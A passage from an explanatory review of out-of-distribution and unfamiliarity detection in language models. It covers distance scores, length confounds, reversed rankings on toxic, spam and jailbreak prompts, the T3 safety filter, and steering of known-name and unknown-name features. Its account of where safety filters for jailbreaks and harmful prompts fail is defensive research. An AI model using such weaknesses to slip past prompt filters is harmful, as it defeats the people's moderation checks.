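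The combined score adds the percentile ranks for perplexity and distance. A summary at the 30th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance scores 120, while one at the 60th and 20th scores 80, so the operator would withhold the first one sooner. This rule withheld summaries of Reddit stories and dialogues first, and the model still summarized almost all BBC and CNN articles until it was abstaining on about 30% of the texts. For translation, the combined τ was 0.361, compared with 0.286 for perplexity alone. The legal texts were among the last the rule rejected, so the detector's failure to flag them helped selective generation.

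The researchers also tested a logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns to tell the vectors of reference texts from those of background texts. On the summarizer's outputs, it detected CNN and Daily Mail articles better than the relative distance did, with an AUROC of 0.989, but it predicted the quality ratings much worse, with a τ of 0.213 over all four collections compared with 0.385 for the relative distance. The classifier gave CNN articles and dialogues similar scores, while the relative distance placed CNN articles between BBC articles and dialogues, which matches their order in quality.

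Ren and colleagues liken perplexity to a measure of aleatoric uncertainty and distance to a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Combining them works better than using either alone, which fits this view, but the correspondence is only approximate. A text can be far from the BBC articles even if the model learned to handle it in pretraining, and then more data would improve the output very little.

### Learning how to pool the tokens

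The method's first step, averaging the token vectors, can discard the information a detector needs. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with texts of two tokens. In familiar texts, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In unfamiliar texts, they lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

Their method, AP-OOD, uses weighted averages and learns the weights. For each of a set of learned vectors w_j, it computes

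pool_j = Σ a_s · z_s, with a_s = exp(β w_j · z_s) / Σ exp(β w_j · z_r), where the second sum runs over all tokens r

Here z_s is the vector of token s, and β sets how strongly the weights favor tokens whose vectors point in the direction of w_j. The method takes the dot product of w_j with pool_j, subtracts the same quantity computed over all the reference texts together, and squares the difference. The distance is the sum of these squares over all j. If β is 0, every token has equal weight. If there are also as many learned vectors as coordinates, the result is the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

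With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the two tokens of a familiar text have dot products of 2 and −2 with w. Their weights are 0.98 and 0.02, so their weighted average has a dot product of 1.93 with w. In an unfamiliar text, both tokens have a dot product of 0 with w, so their weighted average does too. The squared difference between the two averages' dot products is about 3.7, which separates the two kinds of text easily.

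AP-OOD can learn its vectors from reference texts alone. Training makes the average distance of those texts small, while a second term, −Σ log ‖w_j‖², keeps the vectors from shrinking to zero. Together, the two terms favor directions in which the reference texts hardly vary, so a deviation in those directions produces a large distance.

The study's main measure is the false positive rate at 95% true positives, which is the share of unfamiliar texts that the detector accepts as normal when its threshold lets 95% of normal texts pass. Hofmann and colleagues cut this rate from 27.77% to 5.91% on summarization. On translation, they cut it only from 75.19% to 68.13%, so the detector would still accept about two of every three unfamiliar sentences.

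Another version of the paper has slightly different averages, 4.67% and 70.37%, and breaks them down by collection. The largest gain was on CNN and Daily Mail articles, where the share the detector missed fell from 74% to 13%. For the legal texts, it stayed at about 89%. Giving the detector 100,000 sentences from the web as examples of outside text lowered the average on translation to 49%, but the detector then missed 96% of the legal sentences.

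Output perplexity was the best of the older methods on translation. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to how much freedom each task allows. A source sentence leaves little freedom in how to translate it, so high perplexity usually means that the model is performing poorly. An article has many equally good summaries, which raises perplexity even when the model is performing well.

The explanation is reasonable, but it should also apply to the 2022 translator, where output perplexity had an AUROC of 0.343 on technical texts and 0.359 on subtitles. In the newer study, it reached 0.913 on both. Both groups trained a translator of the same general design on WMT15, though Ren and colleagues trained theirs for 2 million steps and Hofmann and colleagues for 100,000. Neither group explains the discrepancy. A detector's result on one translator may therefore not hold for another, even when the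 training data and test texts are nearly the same.

### Models without an encoder

Most current chatbots are decoder-only models, which have no separate encoder and use the same layers to read the prompt and predict what comes next. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested distance scores on decoder-only models from Meta's LLaMA series, with 7 to 65 billion parameters. In these models, each token's vector can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text. Liu and colleagues used this vector instead of an average.

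The tests had two levels of difficulty. In the easy one, the reference set was sentences from film reviews or posts from newsgroups, and the unfamiliar texts came from other collections. Without fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of at least 0.99 for every model size. In the hard one, the texts were requests to an assistant, either all about banking or all about travel. Half of the request types served as the reference set and the other half as unfamiliar text. The smallest model reached an AUROC of about 0.90 on both topics, and the largest reached 0.951 on banking and 0.959 on travel.

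Fine-tuning on the familiar request types raised the smallest model's results to 0.958 and 0.980. Some requests remained hard to separate. For example, the detector could mistake a question about the balance on a customer's bills for one about a bank account balance.

Cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors, did about as well as Mahalanobis distance and needed far fewer examples. With one example of each class, it still reached 0.905 on banking requests, while Mahalanobis distance was no better than guessing because variance can't be estimated from a single example. Liu and colleagues attribute cosine distance's performance to how LLaMA's vectors spread out. The average cosine similarity between two requests was about 0.5 in LLaMA, compared with above 0.99 in RoBERTa, an older and smaller model in which nearly all the vectors pointed the same way.

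The near-perfect results in the easy test apply to the reference set, not the pretraining data. Film reviews and newsgroup posts also differ from other collections in length and format, and a detector could pick up those differences regardless of content.

Hofmann and colleagues ran one of the few tests in which the reference set comes from the pretraining data. They used Pythia-160M, a small decoder-only model trained on the Pile, and tested whether detectors could tell the Pile from posts on 4chan and Twitter, companies' annual reports, articles about long COVID and clinical notes. The perplexity of the text itself had an average AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.678 for the Mahalanobis distance. The distance tended to rank 4chan posts as closer to the reference set than text from the Pile, with an AUROC of 0.353. AP-OOD did best, at 0.867. A single Gaussian may suit BBC articles much better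 than a corpus as varied as the Pile, where the mean lies somewhere between computer code, scientific papers and chat, and text is often far from it.

For larger models, the reference set is also a practical obstacle. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) says that distance methods are good at spotting out-of-distribution inputs but need access to the model's training data. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) adds that even if the training data were available, they would be a poor standard, because a model can perform badly on parts of them. It also reports that in earlier tests of selective generation with large models, whole-text distances did much worse than trivial baselines.

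Their remedy is to use answers that the model got right as the reference set. They fit a Gaussian to the token vectors of these answers at each layer and average the distances of a new answer's tokens. A linear regression, trained on answers of known quality, then uses the distances from all layers to predict the new answer's quality. Across eleven datasets, the researchers found that this method performed as well as or better than the leading alternatives. Because the reference set represents correct answers rather than familiar text, a good score is evidence that the answer is right but provides little evidence about whether the prompt resembled anything in the training data.

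## Distance scores retested on prompts of equal length

Differences in text length may explain some of the near-perfect results for distance scores. Saghir retested several scores using only prompts of similar length. One largely stopped working. Another ranked toxic prompts as more normal than ordinary ones, even though the features it used could separate the two groups.

### Scores built from the path between layers

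A language model passes each token's vector through a stack of layers, and each layer changes the vector a little. Saghir's main score summarizes this path, or trajectory, instead of using only the vector at the end of it. The basic ingredient is the cosine similarity between a token's vectors h in adjacent layers, averaged over all T tokens but the last:

c_l = (1/(T − 1)) · Σ cos( h_l , h_l₊₁ )

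A value near 1 means the vectors hardly changed direction between the two layers. Five of the score's nine features come from these values, such as their average and minimum over all layers. Two more describe how the spread of the vectors across tokens changes from layer to layer. The last two compare the output of each layer's attention, where tokens exchange information, with the output of a small network that processes each token separately.

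Each prompt becomes a list of nine numbers. The score is the prompt's Mahalanobis distance from the reference set of normal prompts, and a larger distance counts as more unusual. The four main tasks were to tell toxic chatbot conversations from non-toxic ones, hateful tweets from ordinary ones, spam text messages from ordinary ones, and jailbreaks (prompts written to make a chatbot break its rules) from harmless prompts. Most of the tests used Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba. Saghir picked the nine features from 21 candidates using labeled examples, and later repeated the tests on examples that weren't used to pick them.

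### What length contributes

Spam messages in the data were on average 2.3 times as long as ordinary messages, and jailbreaks were 3.3 times as long as harmless prompts. A score can therefore beat chance by measuring length alone. For example, if 80% of spam messages were long but only 20% of ordinary ones were, a score that recorded only "long" or "short" would have an AUROC of 0.80, but it would be no better than guessing among messages of the same length.

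To remove the gap, Saghir sorted the prompts by number of tokens and divided them into up to ten bins. From each bin he kept equal numbers of normal and unusual prompts, and he dropped any bin that held only one kind. Besides the trajectory distance, he tested versions of three published scores, which he had adapted to work on prompts. These are the AUROCs before and after matching:

| Score | Spam | Jailbreaks | Toxic chat | Hate speech |
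|---|---|---|---|---|
| D²HScore | 0.919 → 0.530 | 0.836 → 0.455 | 0.678 → 0.504 | 0.551 → 0.514 |
| CED | 0.890 → 0.828 | 0.839 → 0.626 | 0.566 → 0.520 | 0.561 → 0.573 |
| TV-Score | 0.528 → 0.805 | 0.300 → 0.533 | 0.311 → 0.411 | 0.395 → 0.415 |
| Trajectory distance | 0.828 → 0.848 | 0.765 → 0.850 | 0.419 → 0.420 | 0.379 → 0.395 |

D²HScore combines how widely the token vectors scatter within a layer with how far the average of the most important tokens moves between layers. It was close to guessing at detecting spam among messages of similar length, although it had looked like the best of the four detectors when lengths varied.

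Length differences can also hide a useful signal. TV-Score measures how much a text's distance from the reference set jumps between layers. Its AUROC on spam rose from 0.528 to 0.805 after the texts were matched for length. The score starts by averaging a text's token vectors, and averages over more tokens vary less, so long texts presumably tend to get low scores. That would have made the longer spam messages look normal.

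A high AUROC that depends on length is poor evidence that the model's internal vectors contain anything useful. Spam does differ in length from other messages, and a spam filter may use that difference, but counting tokens doesn't require a language model, and a spammer can easily write shorter messages.

Matching also changes which prompts are in the test. For the trajectory distance, matching kept only 30% of the inputs in the spam task, so the matched figures cover only lengths found in both spam and ordinary messages. D²HScore could have dropped partly because the remaining messages are harder to classify for reasons other than length. Ruling that out would require changing the length of the same messages and scoring them again.

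### A classifier and a distance on the same features

The last row of the table shows a failure that length doesn't explain. The trajectory distance had an AUROC below 0.5 on toxic chat and hate speech both before and after matching.

The nine features contain some information about toxicity, but the distance score uses it badly. Saghir trained a linear classifier on the same features, using labeled examples from both tasks. On held-out tweets of matched length, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.644, compared with 0.444 for the distance score. On toxic chat, the figures were 0.656 and 0.457. An AUROC of 0.644 is still poor for a hate speech filter.

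Most of that information seems to lie in a prompt's direction from the reference set rather than its distance. When Saghir trained another classifier on the distance alone, it reached just 0.547 on hate speech and 0.537 on toxic chat, even though it could fit nonlinear relationships.

Reversing the score would raise the AUROC from 0.444 to 0.556. But the same reversal would lower the trajectory distance's AUROC on held-out spam from 0.742 to 0.258, and an operator who has only normal examples can't tell whether to reverse the score. With about 50 labeled examples of each kind, Saghir could choose the right direction for all four tasks, but this raised the average AUROC only from 0.575 to 0.625.

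The held-out samples were small, and the 95% interval for toxic chat ran from 0.374 to 0.540, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. The best evidence for the reversal comes from two further datasets, for which Saghir fixed the features and the score's direction before computing any test features. On Civil Comments, a collection of online comments rated for toxicity, the AUROC was 0.467, with an interval of 0.448 to 0.487. An earlier, smaller run on the same collection had been inconclusive. The effect is not limited to toxic language, since the AUROC was also below 0.5 on ironic tweets, with non-ironic tweets as the reference. It was 0.435, compared with 0.614 for a classifier trained on labels.

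### Why a farther group can score as closer

The toxic prompts have lower distance scores than the normal prompts because they are more tightly grouped, even though their center is farther from the center of the reference set.

With one feature, the reason takes only a line of algebra. Let μ be the mean of the reference set and ν the mean of the group we are scoring. For any prompt z in the group, z − μ = (z − ν) + (ν − μ). When we square this and average over the group, the cross term disappears, because the deviations z − ν average to zero:

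average of (z − μ)² = (ν − μ)² + average of (z − ν)²

The first term is the displacement of the group's center, and the second is the group's spread around its own center. For the nine-feature Mahalanobis distance the same identity reads

E[ q(z) ] = (ν − μ)ᵀ P (ν − μ) + tr( P C )

where q is the squared distance, P is the inverse of the reference set's covariance matrix (with a small constant added for stability), C is the group's own covariance matrix, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. The identity holds for groups of any shape.

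Take four normal prompts and four toxic ones, with a single feature and a reference mean of 0:

| Group | Feature values | Displacement | Spread | Mean squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prompts | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Toxic prompts | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Toxic prompts, spread equalized | −2.16, 1, 1, 4.16 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The center of the toxic prompts is farther away, but their distances are much smaller, and the AUROC of the distance is 0.25. Ranking prompts by the feature itself, with higher values as more toxic, gives an AUROC of 0.625. The problem is the distance, which treats −3 and 3 alike and so discards the fact that toxic prompts lie on one side.

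Images of house numbers get high likelihoods from a model trained on photographs for a similar reason: they vary less than the photographs do. It is not known why toxic prompts are the tighter group here. Non-toxic conversation may be more varied because it covers almost every subject, but that would not obviously explain the result for ironic tweets.

### Changing only the spread

The identity concerns averages, whereas the AUROC compares individual prompts. To find out how much the spread matters for the ranking, Saghir moved each unusual prompt's features away from or toward the center of its own group, all by the same factor, until both groups had equal spread. The last row of the small table above does this with a factor of 3.16. In the real data the factors were modest, such as 1.12 for hate speech. The table below compares unusual prompts with normal ones, so a negative number means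 a tighter or closer group:

| Task | Difference in displacement | Difference in spread | Total | AUROC | AUROC with equal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | +0.382 | −2.075 | −1.693 | 0.444 | 0.545 |
| Toxic chat | +0.734 | −2.437 | −1.702 | 0.457 | 0.572 |
| Civil Comments | +0.183 | −0.529 | −0.346 | 0.467 | 0.488 |
| Jailbreaks | +4.064 | −1.078 | +2.986 | 0.657 | 0.685 |
| Spam | +5.089 | +4.335 | +9.424 | 0.742 | 0.636 |

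A 12% stretch raised the AUROC for hate speech from below 0.5 to above it, although the interval for the new figure still includes 0.5. Spam detection got worse because spam messages were the more scattered group, and their scatter had been helping the detector. On Civil Comments, equalizing gave the toxic comments the larger mean squared distance, but the AUROC stayed below 0.5. In the small example, equalizing also gives the toxic prompts the larger mean squared distance, 6 against 5, but most of it comes from one distant prompt, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

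This shows that spread can determine the ranking, but it isn't a usable fix because it requires knowing which prompts are toxic and may produce feature values that no text would have.

The reversal does not hold for every dataset. Of ten other datasets for which Saghir already had features, five gave an AUROC clearly above 0.5, including 0.792 for encyclopedia topics and 0.711 for prompt injections (instructions that an outsider hides in a model's input), and five were inconclusive. Results on the four main tasks were similar across five models with 360 million to 4 billion parameters, but nobody has repeated the test on much larger models.

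The results also depend on the score. Saghir compared the trajectory distance with a simpler one, the average cosine distance between a text's final-layer vector and its ten nearest neighbors in the reference set. The simpler distance did better on all six collections of topics and request types he tried. For example, its AUROC for telling sports news from world news was 0.904, against 0.681 for the trajectory distance. But on toxic chat its AUROC was 0.302, an even stronger reversal. Perplexity ranked toxic chat in the right direction (0.591) but reversed on spam (0.298).

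### Detectors that answer another question

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that such failures should be expected. A distance score measures how far a model's features for an input are from those of its training examples. An uncertainty score measures how unsure the model is about which of its known labels to assign. Neither measures whether the input came from a different source, and Li and colleagues hold that no adjustment to the formulas will change that.

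Their evidence comes mainly from image classifiers. They trained one to 95% accuracy on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. A classifier can tell cats from airplanes without any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, so the dogs' features were very close to the cats'.

A detector can also fail when the features do differ. Li and colleagues took classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and kept only the feature directions that best separated one set of unfamiliar images from familiar ones. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but directions chosen for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others. Someone with only familiar examples can't know which directions to keep, and Saghir's hate speech features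 present the same difficulty.

Uncertainty scores were sometimes low for unfamiliar images and high for familiar ones. A classifier trained only on cars and trucks labeled dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks. Classifiers also gave high uncertainty scores to ImageNet photographs that contained several objects, although these came from the same source as the training images. Across 14 models and three collections of unfamiliar images, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

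Adding a class for "anything else" helped only when the training examples for that class resembled the unfamiliar examples in the test. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then assigned bottles and cans to that class, but not hamsters or mice.

One difficulty is that "different" depends on what the user cares about. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the pictures show dogs and half show cats, each dog breed makes up 0.05% of the collection and each cat breed 5%. A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would rate every dog as a hundred times less likely than any cat. Those ratings are useless to someone who wants to detect birds. That user would need a model that ignores breeds, and must have some idea of what the outsiders will be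 to choose what the model should ignore.

### How far the argument reaches language models

In their one test on text, Li and colleagues used a version of BART, an older language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They gave it sentence pairs based on image captions and pairs made from Wikipedia questions. With the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar pairs, uncertainty scores also passed 95% to 96% of the caption pairs and 83% to 88% of the Wikipedia pairs. A random score would pass 95%, so these scores were no better than random at identifying the source of the caption pairs. But judging caption pairs is the same task the model had learned, and an operator might be glad to let them through, as with the legal texts that the translator handled well.

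BART had become a classifier with three labels, and the argument about dogs and cats is strongest for models of that kind. A model trained to predict the next token of almost any text has good reason to represent the difference between cats and dogs, or between a banking question and a cooking question. Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining generally improves detection, though they add that it doesn't remove the problem. Even with the largest image model they tested, which had learned from images at internet scale, a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar examples still fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a hard set. (The classifier was linear, so a more flexible one might do better.)

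Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) provide the best recent evidence that pretraining supplies the necessary features, in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They left Qwen3 models unchanged, averaged each text's token vectors, and computed each average's Mahalanobis distance from an unlabeled reference set. When the reference set was the supported requests in CLINC150, a collection of requests to an assistant, the AUROC for detecting unsupported requests rose from 0.856 with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.903 with 4 billion. When the reference set was sentences from film reviews and the unfamiliar text came from other collections, the AUROC was 0.939 for the smaller model and 0.951 for the larger.

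Barkley and colleagues also built a more elaborate detector, ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model on the vectors to judge how typical a new vector is of its surroundings. On the film reviews, ReSCOPED scored 0.764 with the smallest Qwen3 model, far below the plain distance, but 0.949 with the largest. They conclude that the choice of detector matters less as the underlying model improves. BERT, though much older and smaller, reached 0.965 on the film reviews with the plain distance, higher than any Qwen3 model.

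Barkley and colleagues describe no control for length. This is a serious omission for the film reviews, because texts in other collections may well be longer or shorter. It probably matters less for CLINC150, where both groups are requests from one benchmark. Saghir also tested CLINC150 with the smallest Qwen3 model, after matching the number of words, and his nearest-neighbor distance had an AUROC of 0.668, well below Barkley and colleagues' 0.856. The two studies measured distance differently, so length may explain only part of the difference. Applying Barkley and colleagues' detector to matched requests would show how much.

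### Modeling only acceptable prompts

*Trust The Typical*, by Ganguly and colleagues, reports some of its strongest results on toxic and hateful text, where most of Saghir's reversals occurred. It argues that a safety filter should learn what acceptable prompts look like instead of collecting examples of harmful ones, because attackers will always find new ones. Its reference set has about 40,000 prompts, mostly from instruction and conversation datasets for training assistants.

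The method, called T3, uses three embedding models and computes four numbers with each:

1. Around every reference prompt, T3 draws a ball just large enough to hold that prompt's nearest neighbors in the reference set. It records whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and in how many.
2. Around the new prompt, it draws a ball just large enough to hold the nearest neighbors among the other prompts under test. It records whether this ball contains any reference prompts, and what share of them.

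T3 learns how these twelve numbers vary for acceptable prompts and flags a prompt whose numbers don't fit. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, the better of two versions had an AUROC of 0.994. When it caught 95% of the offensive tweets, it wrongly flagged 2% of acceptable prompts, compared with 52% for the best existing moderation tool tested. It did nearly as well on several other collections of hateful posts.

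But the acceptable examples were written for an assistant and the offensive ones were posts on social media, so a detector that merely recognized tweets would also score very well. Ganguly and colleagues report no results matched for length, and length is only one of many differences between a tweet and an instruction. On Civil Comments, T3 scored 0.968 with assistant prompts as normal, while Saghir's distance scored 0.467 with non-toxic comments from the same collection as normal. The detectors are very different, so the choice of reference may not explain the whole gap, but T3's task was much easier.

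Results were mixed when the acceptable and harmful text came from the same source. Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on pairs of chatbot replies, treating the reply people preferred as safe. No method did much better than guessing, and the researchers note that the preferred replies also contained toxic material. OR-Bench is a fairer test and provides stronger evidence for T3. T3 used the benchmark's harmless prompts, which chatbots often refuse by mistake, as its reference, and the harmful prompts came from the same benchmark. T3 reached an AUROC of 0.934. However, it flagged 22% to 25% of the harmless prompts when set to catch 95% of the harmful ones, while a version of Meta's Llama Guard, a model trained to recognize harmful text, flagged 15%.

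The study also contains reversed rankings of the kind Saghir describes. As a baseline, Ganguly and colleagues applied the plain Mahalanobis distance to sentence embeddings, which gave an AUROC of 0.272 on AdvBench, the list of plainly worded harmful requests, and 0.224 on a similar collection. An AUROC of 0.224 means that the distance separates the groups fairly well but in the wrong direction, though Ganguly and colleagues treat such figures as a sign that the older methods don't work. The reversal may occur because brief, direct requests form a tight group near the center of a varied reference set, but nobody has measured the displacement and spread in this case.

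T3's low false-alarm rates also depend on the other prompts under test. In a separate comparison, T3 flagged under 2% of acceptable prompts with the numbers from step 2, and between 21% and 35% without them. If a batch holds many similar harmful prompts, each has close neighbors in the batch, so the ball around it is small and unlikely to reach any reference prompt. A single harmful prompt among thousands of ordinary ones would have a larger ball, which might well contain reference prompts. The rates that Ganguly and colleagues measured may therefore not hold for a chatbot that receives mostly harmless prompts.

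## Internal signals that a name is unfamiliar

All the distance detectors need collected examples of normal text. A language model may also have an internal signal, learned in pretraining, that something in the prompt is unfamiliar. Most of the evidence concerns names. Unlike a glitch token, an invented name usually consists of well-trained tokens, so any sign that it is new has to appear in the model's activations.

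### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar in Google's Gemma 2 models. They took basketball players, movies, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the model complete facts about them, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the names in between. The labels therefore reflect what the model could recall rather than what its training data contained, and a few lucky guesses could put a name in the wrong group.

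They used sparse autoencoders to search the activations at the last token of each name. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vector x as a fixed vector b plus a weighted sum of directions d_j from a large dictionary, x ≈ b + Σ a_j · d_j. A penalty during training keeps almost all the weights a_j at zero, so each direction, or feature, tends to be active for one recognizable kind of input.

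The researchers scored each feature by how much more often it was active on unknown names than on known ones. A feature active on 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.7. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name, so a feature that worked only for movies would rank low. The best features were in the middle layers. One feature for unknown names is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", while its counterpart for known names is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The feature for unknown names therefore responds even to new combinations of ordinary words.

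Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, measured how well each of the two features separates known from unknown names on 800 held-out examples. The known-name feature had an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-name feature had an AUROC of 0.745.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff, which is the closest they came to testing for absence from the pretraining data. On these titles, the features for unknown names were active more often than the features for known names. The test isn't conclusive, because a new song can share its title with an older one.

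### Switching the features on and off

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features affect behavior by adding each feature's direction to the activations of Gemma 2's chat version, scaled to about twice the activations' usual length. With the unknown-name feature added, the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. With the known-name feature added, it made up facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had declined to discuss without the added feature. When the researchers changed the weights so that no layer could add anything to the activations along the unknown-name direction, the model declined far less often.

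The autoencoders learned these features from the base model, which had no chat training, so the distinction between known and unknown names came from pretraining. Chat training presumably linked this distinction to declining to answer.

Experiments on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest how that connection works. When the model runs as a plain text predictor, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", although it has no information about him. When a user asks in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model says it can't find a record of him.

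The model seems to decline by default. Almost any question in a chat activates a group of "can't answer" features, and a name activates unfamiliar-name features that strengthen them. If the name is Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers inhibit both groups, and the model answers "Basketball". Artificially activating the known-answer features on the Batkin question makes the model name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes produces words like "Underspecified".

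This is only part of the mechanism. Activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question isn't enough to make the model decline, and the interventions that do work must be quite strong compared with the features' activity on the original questions.

Che and Li found a similar weakness in the Gemma features. They reproduced the original steering result, which raised the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79%. But the steering raised the unknown-name feature to about 118, while its highest natural value on 400 questions was about 32. When they set the feature to 15.5, already high for a natural value, the share rose only from 37.0% to 38.5%, well within the margin of error.

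They also tested a broader direction, the difference between the average activations for unknown and known names. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model declined 45 percentage points more often on unknown names than on matched known ones. Copying the direction's value from the unknown-name prompts into the known-name prompts reproduced 89% of that gap, but copying the known-name value into the unknown-name prompts removed only 7% of it. This may be because other parts of the network carry the same information. Some form of familiarity seems able to influence whether Llama declines, but there is little evidence that Gemma relies on the single feature. The features could still be useful as detectors, since a detector only needs to correlate with unfamiliarity.

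### Spelling and exposure

A detector can also succeed because invented names look invented. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) put 100 questions to Gemma 2 2B, half of them about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe separated the two halves perfectly from the fifth layer on. However, the length of the name's input embedding, before any layer had processed it, was enough to classify 83% of the questions correctly.

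*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) describes a harder test, which used the names of 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, along with 240 invented names. The invented names followed Polish word formation and had about as many tokens as the real ones. Brzezinka trained a probe on the activations at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. Across the largest models of four families, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.859 to 0.934. A classifier given only the letters of the names reached 0.786, so spelling could explain much of the result but not all.

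The same study has the best evidence that pretraining shapes the signal. Among the real names, Brzezinka compared the probe's score with Wikipedia page views, a rough stand-in for how much the model had read about each one. The correlation was 0.57 for the 11-billion-parameter version of Bielik, a Polish model, and at most 0.11 for Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3. In two other models, the correlation rose after additional pretraining on Polish text, from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other, with the same architecture and tokenizer.

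A model does not necessarily act on this signal. Among the four largest models, Gemma 4 declined in 44% of its answers about real names and 62% of those about invented ones, while the other three never declined in 1,600 answers each. Gemma's refusals also partly reflected the type of question, since it declined more than half the time on real people but only 3% of the time on cities. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) also found that, when asked about named people, some models often declined while others always wrote a confident biography. A fluent answer is therefore no evidence that the name was familiar to the model, although a probe may still detect whether it was.

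### A familiar name and an unanswerable question

A model can recognize a name and still lack the information to answer a particular question about that person. The training data contain a great deal about Michael Jordan, but presumably nothing about what he ate for breakfast on March 3, 1987. A signal that responds only to the name would be the same for that question as for one about which sport he played.

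Claude 3.5 Haiku made a mistake of this kind when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Some of the known-name and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. Suppressing them made the model decline to answer. When the question was about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, none of the known-answer features were active and the model declined without any intervention.

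In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied models' errors on 12,293 factual questions. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together. The researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its prediction changed. They called a wrong answer associated if it depended on the name at least as much as correct answers did on average, and unassociated otherwise.

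With Llama 3 8B, existing detectors distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of about 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors. Some of this difference results from the labeling, because the researchers selected associated errors for their resemblance to correct answers in one respect. But the two kinds of error also differed in ways that the labeling didn't guarantee. For instance, the vectors for the subject's name were about as long for associated errors as for correct answers, and up to 5% shorter for unassociated errors.

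Associated errors matter most for the names people are likely to ask about, since they made up 29% of all errors on the most popular subjects but only about 1% on the least popular. Training the model to decline also worked much less well on them. After training, it declined 82% of the questions that had produced unassociated errors but only 33% of those that had produced associated ones.

Recognizing a name can also mislead current models. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, which recognized 93% to 99% of 995 public figures. They wrote short texts about ordinary people who shared these names and asked for each person's occupation. If a text said only that the person had joined a choir, for example, the correct answer was "cannot determine". But GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more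 often than it gave that same occupation to a person with an invented name. This happened only with names it recognized. A one-sentence reminder that the person was not the celebrity eliminated the effect.

The opposite error also occurs, because a model can fail to recall something that its training data settled. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) asked a model who wrote certain academic papers. For papers with at most two citations, the model could almost never name the authors unaided, but it picked the right list out of four more often than chance. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) likewise found that models can verify some answers that they can't produce. Names like these could count as unknown under Ferrando and colleagues' definition.

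A model can also fail to use what it has learned about something when the prompt calls it by a rare name. Che and Li asked Gemma about the same things under common and rare names, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation, BFP4F. Accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common names. Copying the whole activation vector from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered nearly all of the difference, while copying only the known-name feature recovered none.

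The signal therefore only partly indicates whether a name is absent from the pretraining data. Rare names tend to get lower familiarity scores than common ones, but a low score can't show that a name never occurred. Jung and Gonen found that models behave similarly on invented concepts and on rare real ones. Researchers don't have to choose a reference set to use the signal, but they do need labeled names to find it. The signal is least informative about whether the data determine the answer. Qwen3's probe separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.859, but the model answered mostly correctly for only 7 of 240 real names.

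### Estimating the training mean from the output matrix

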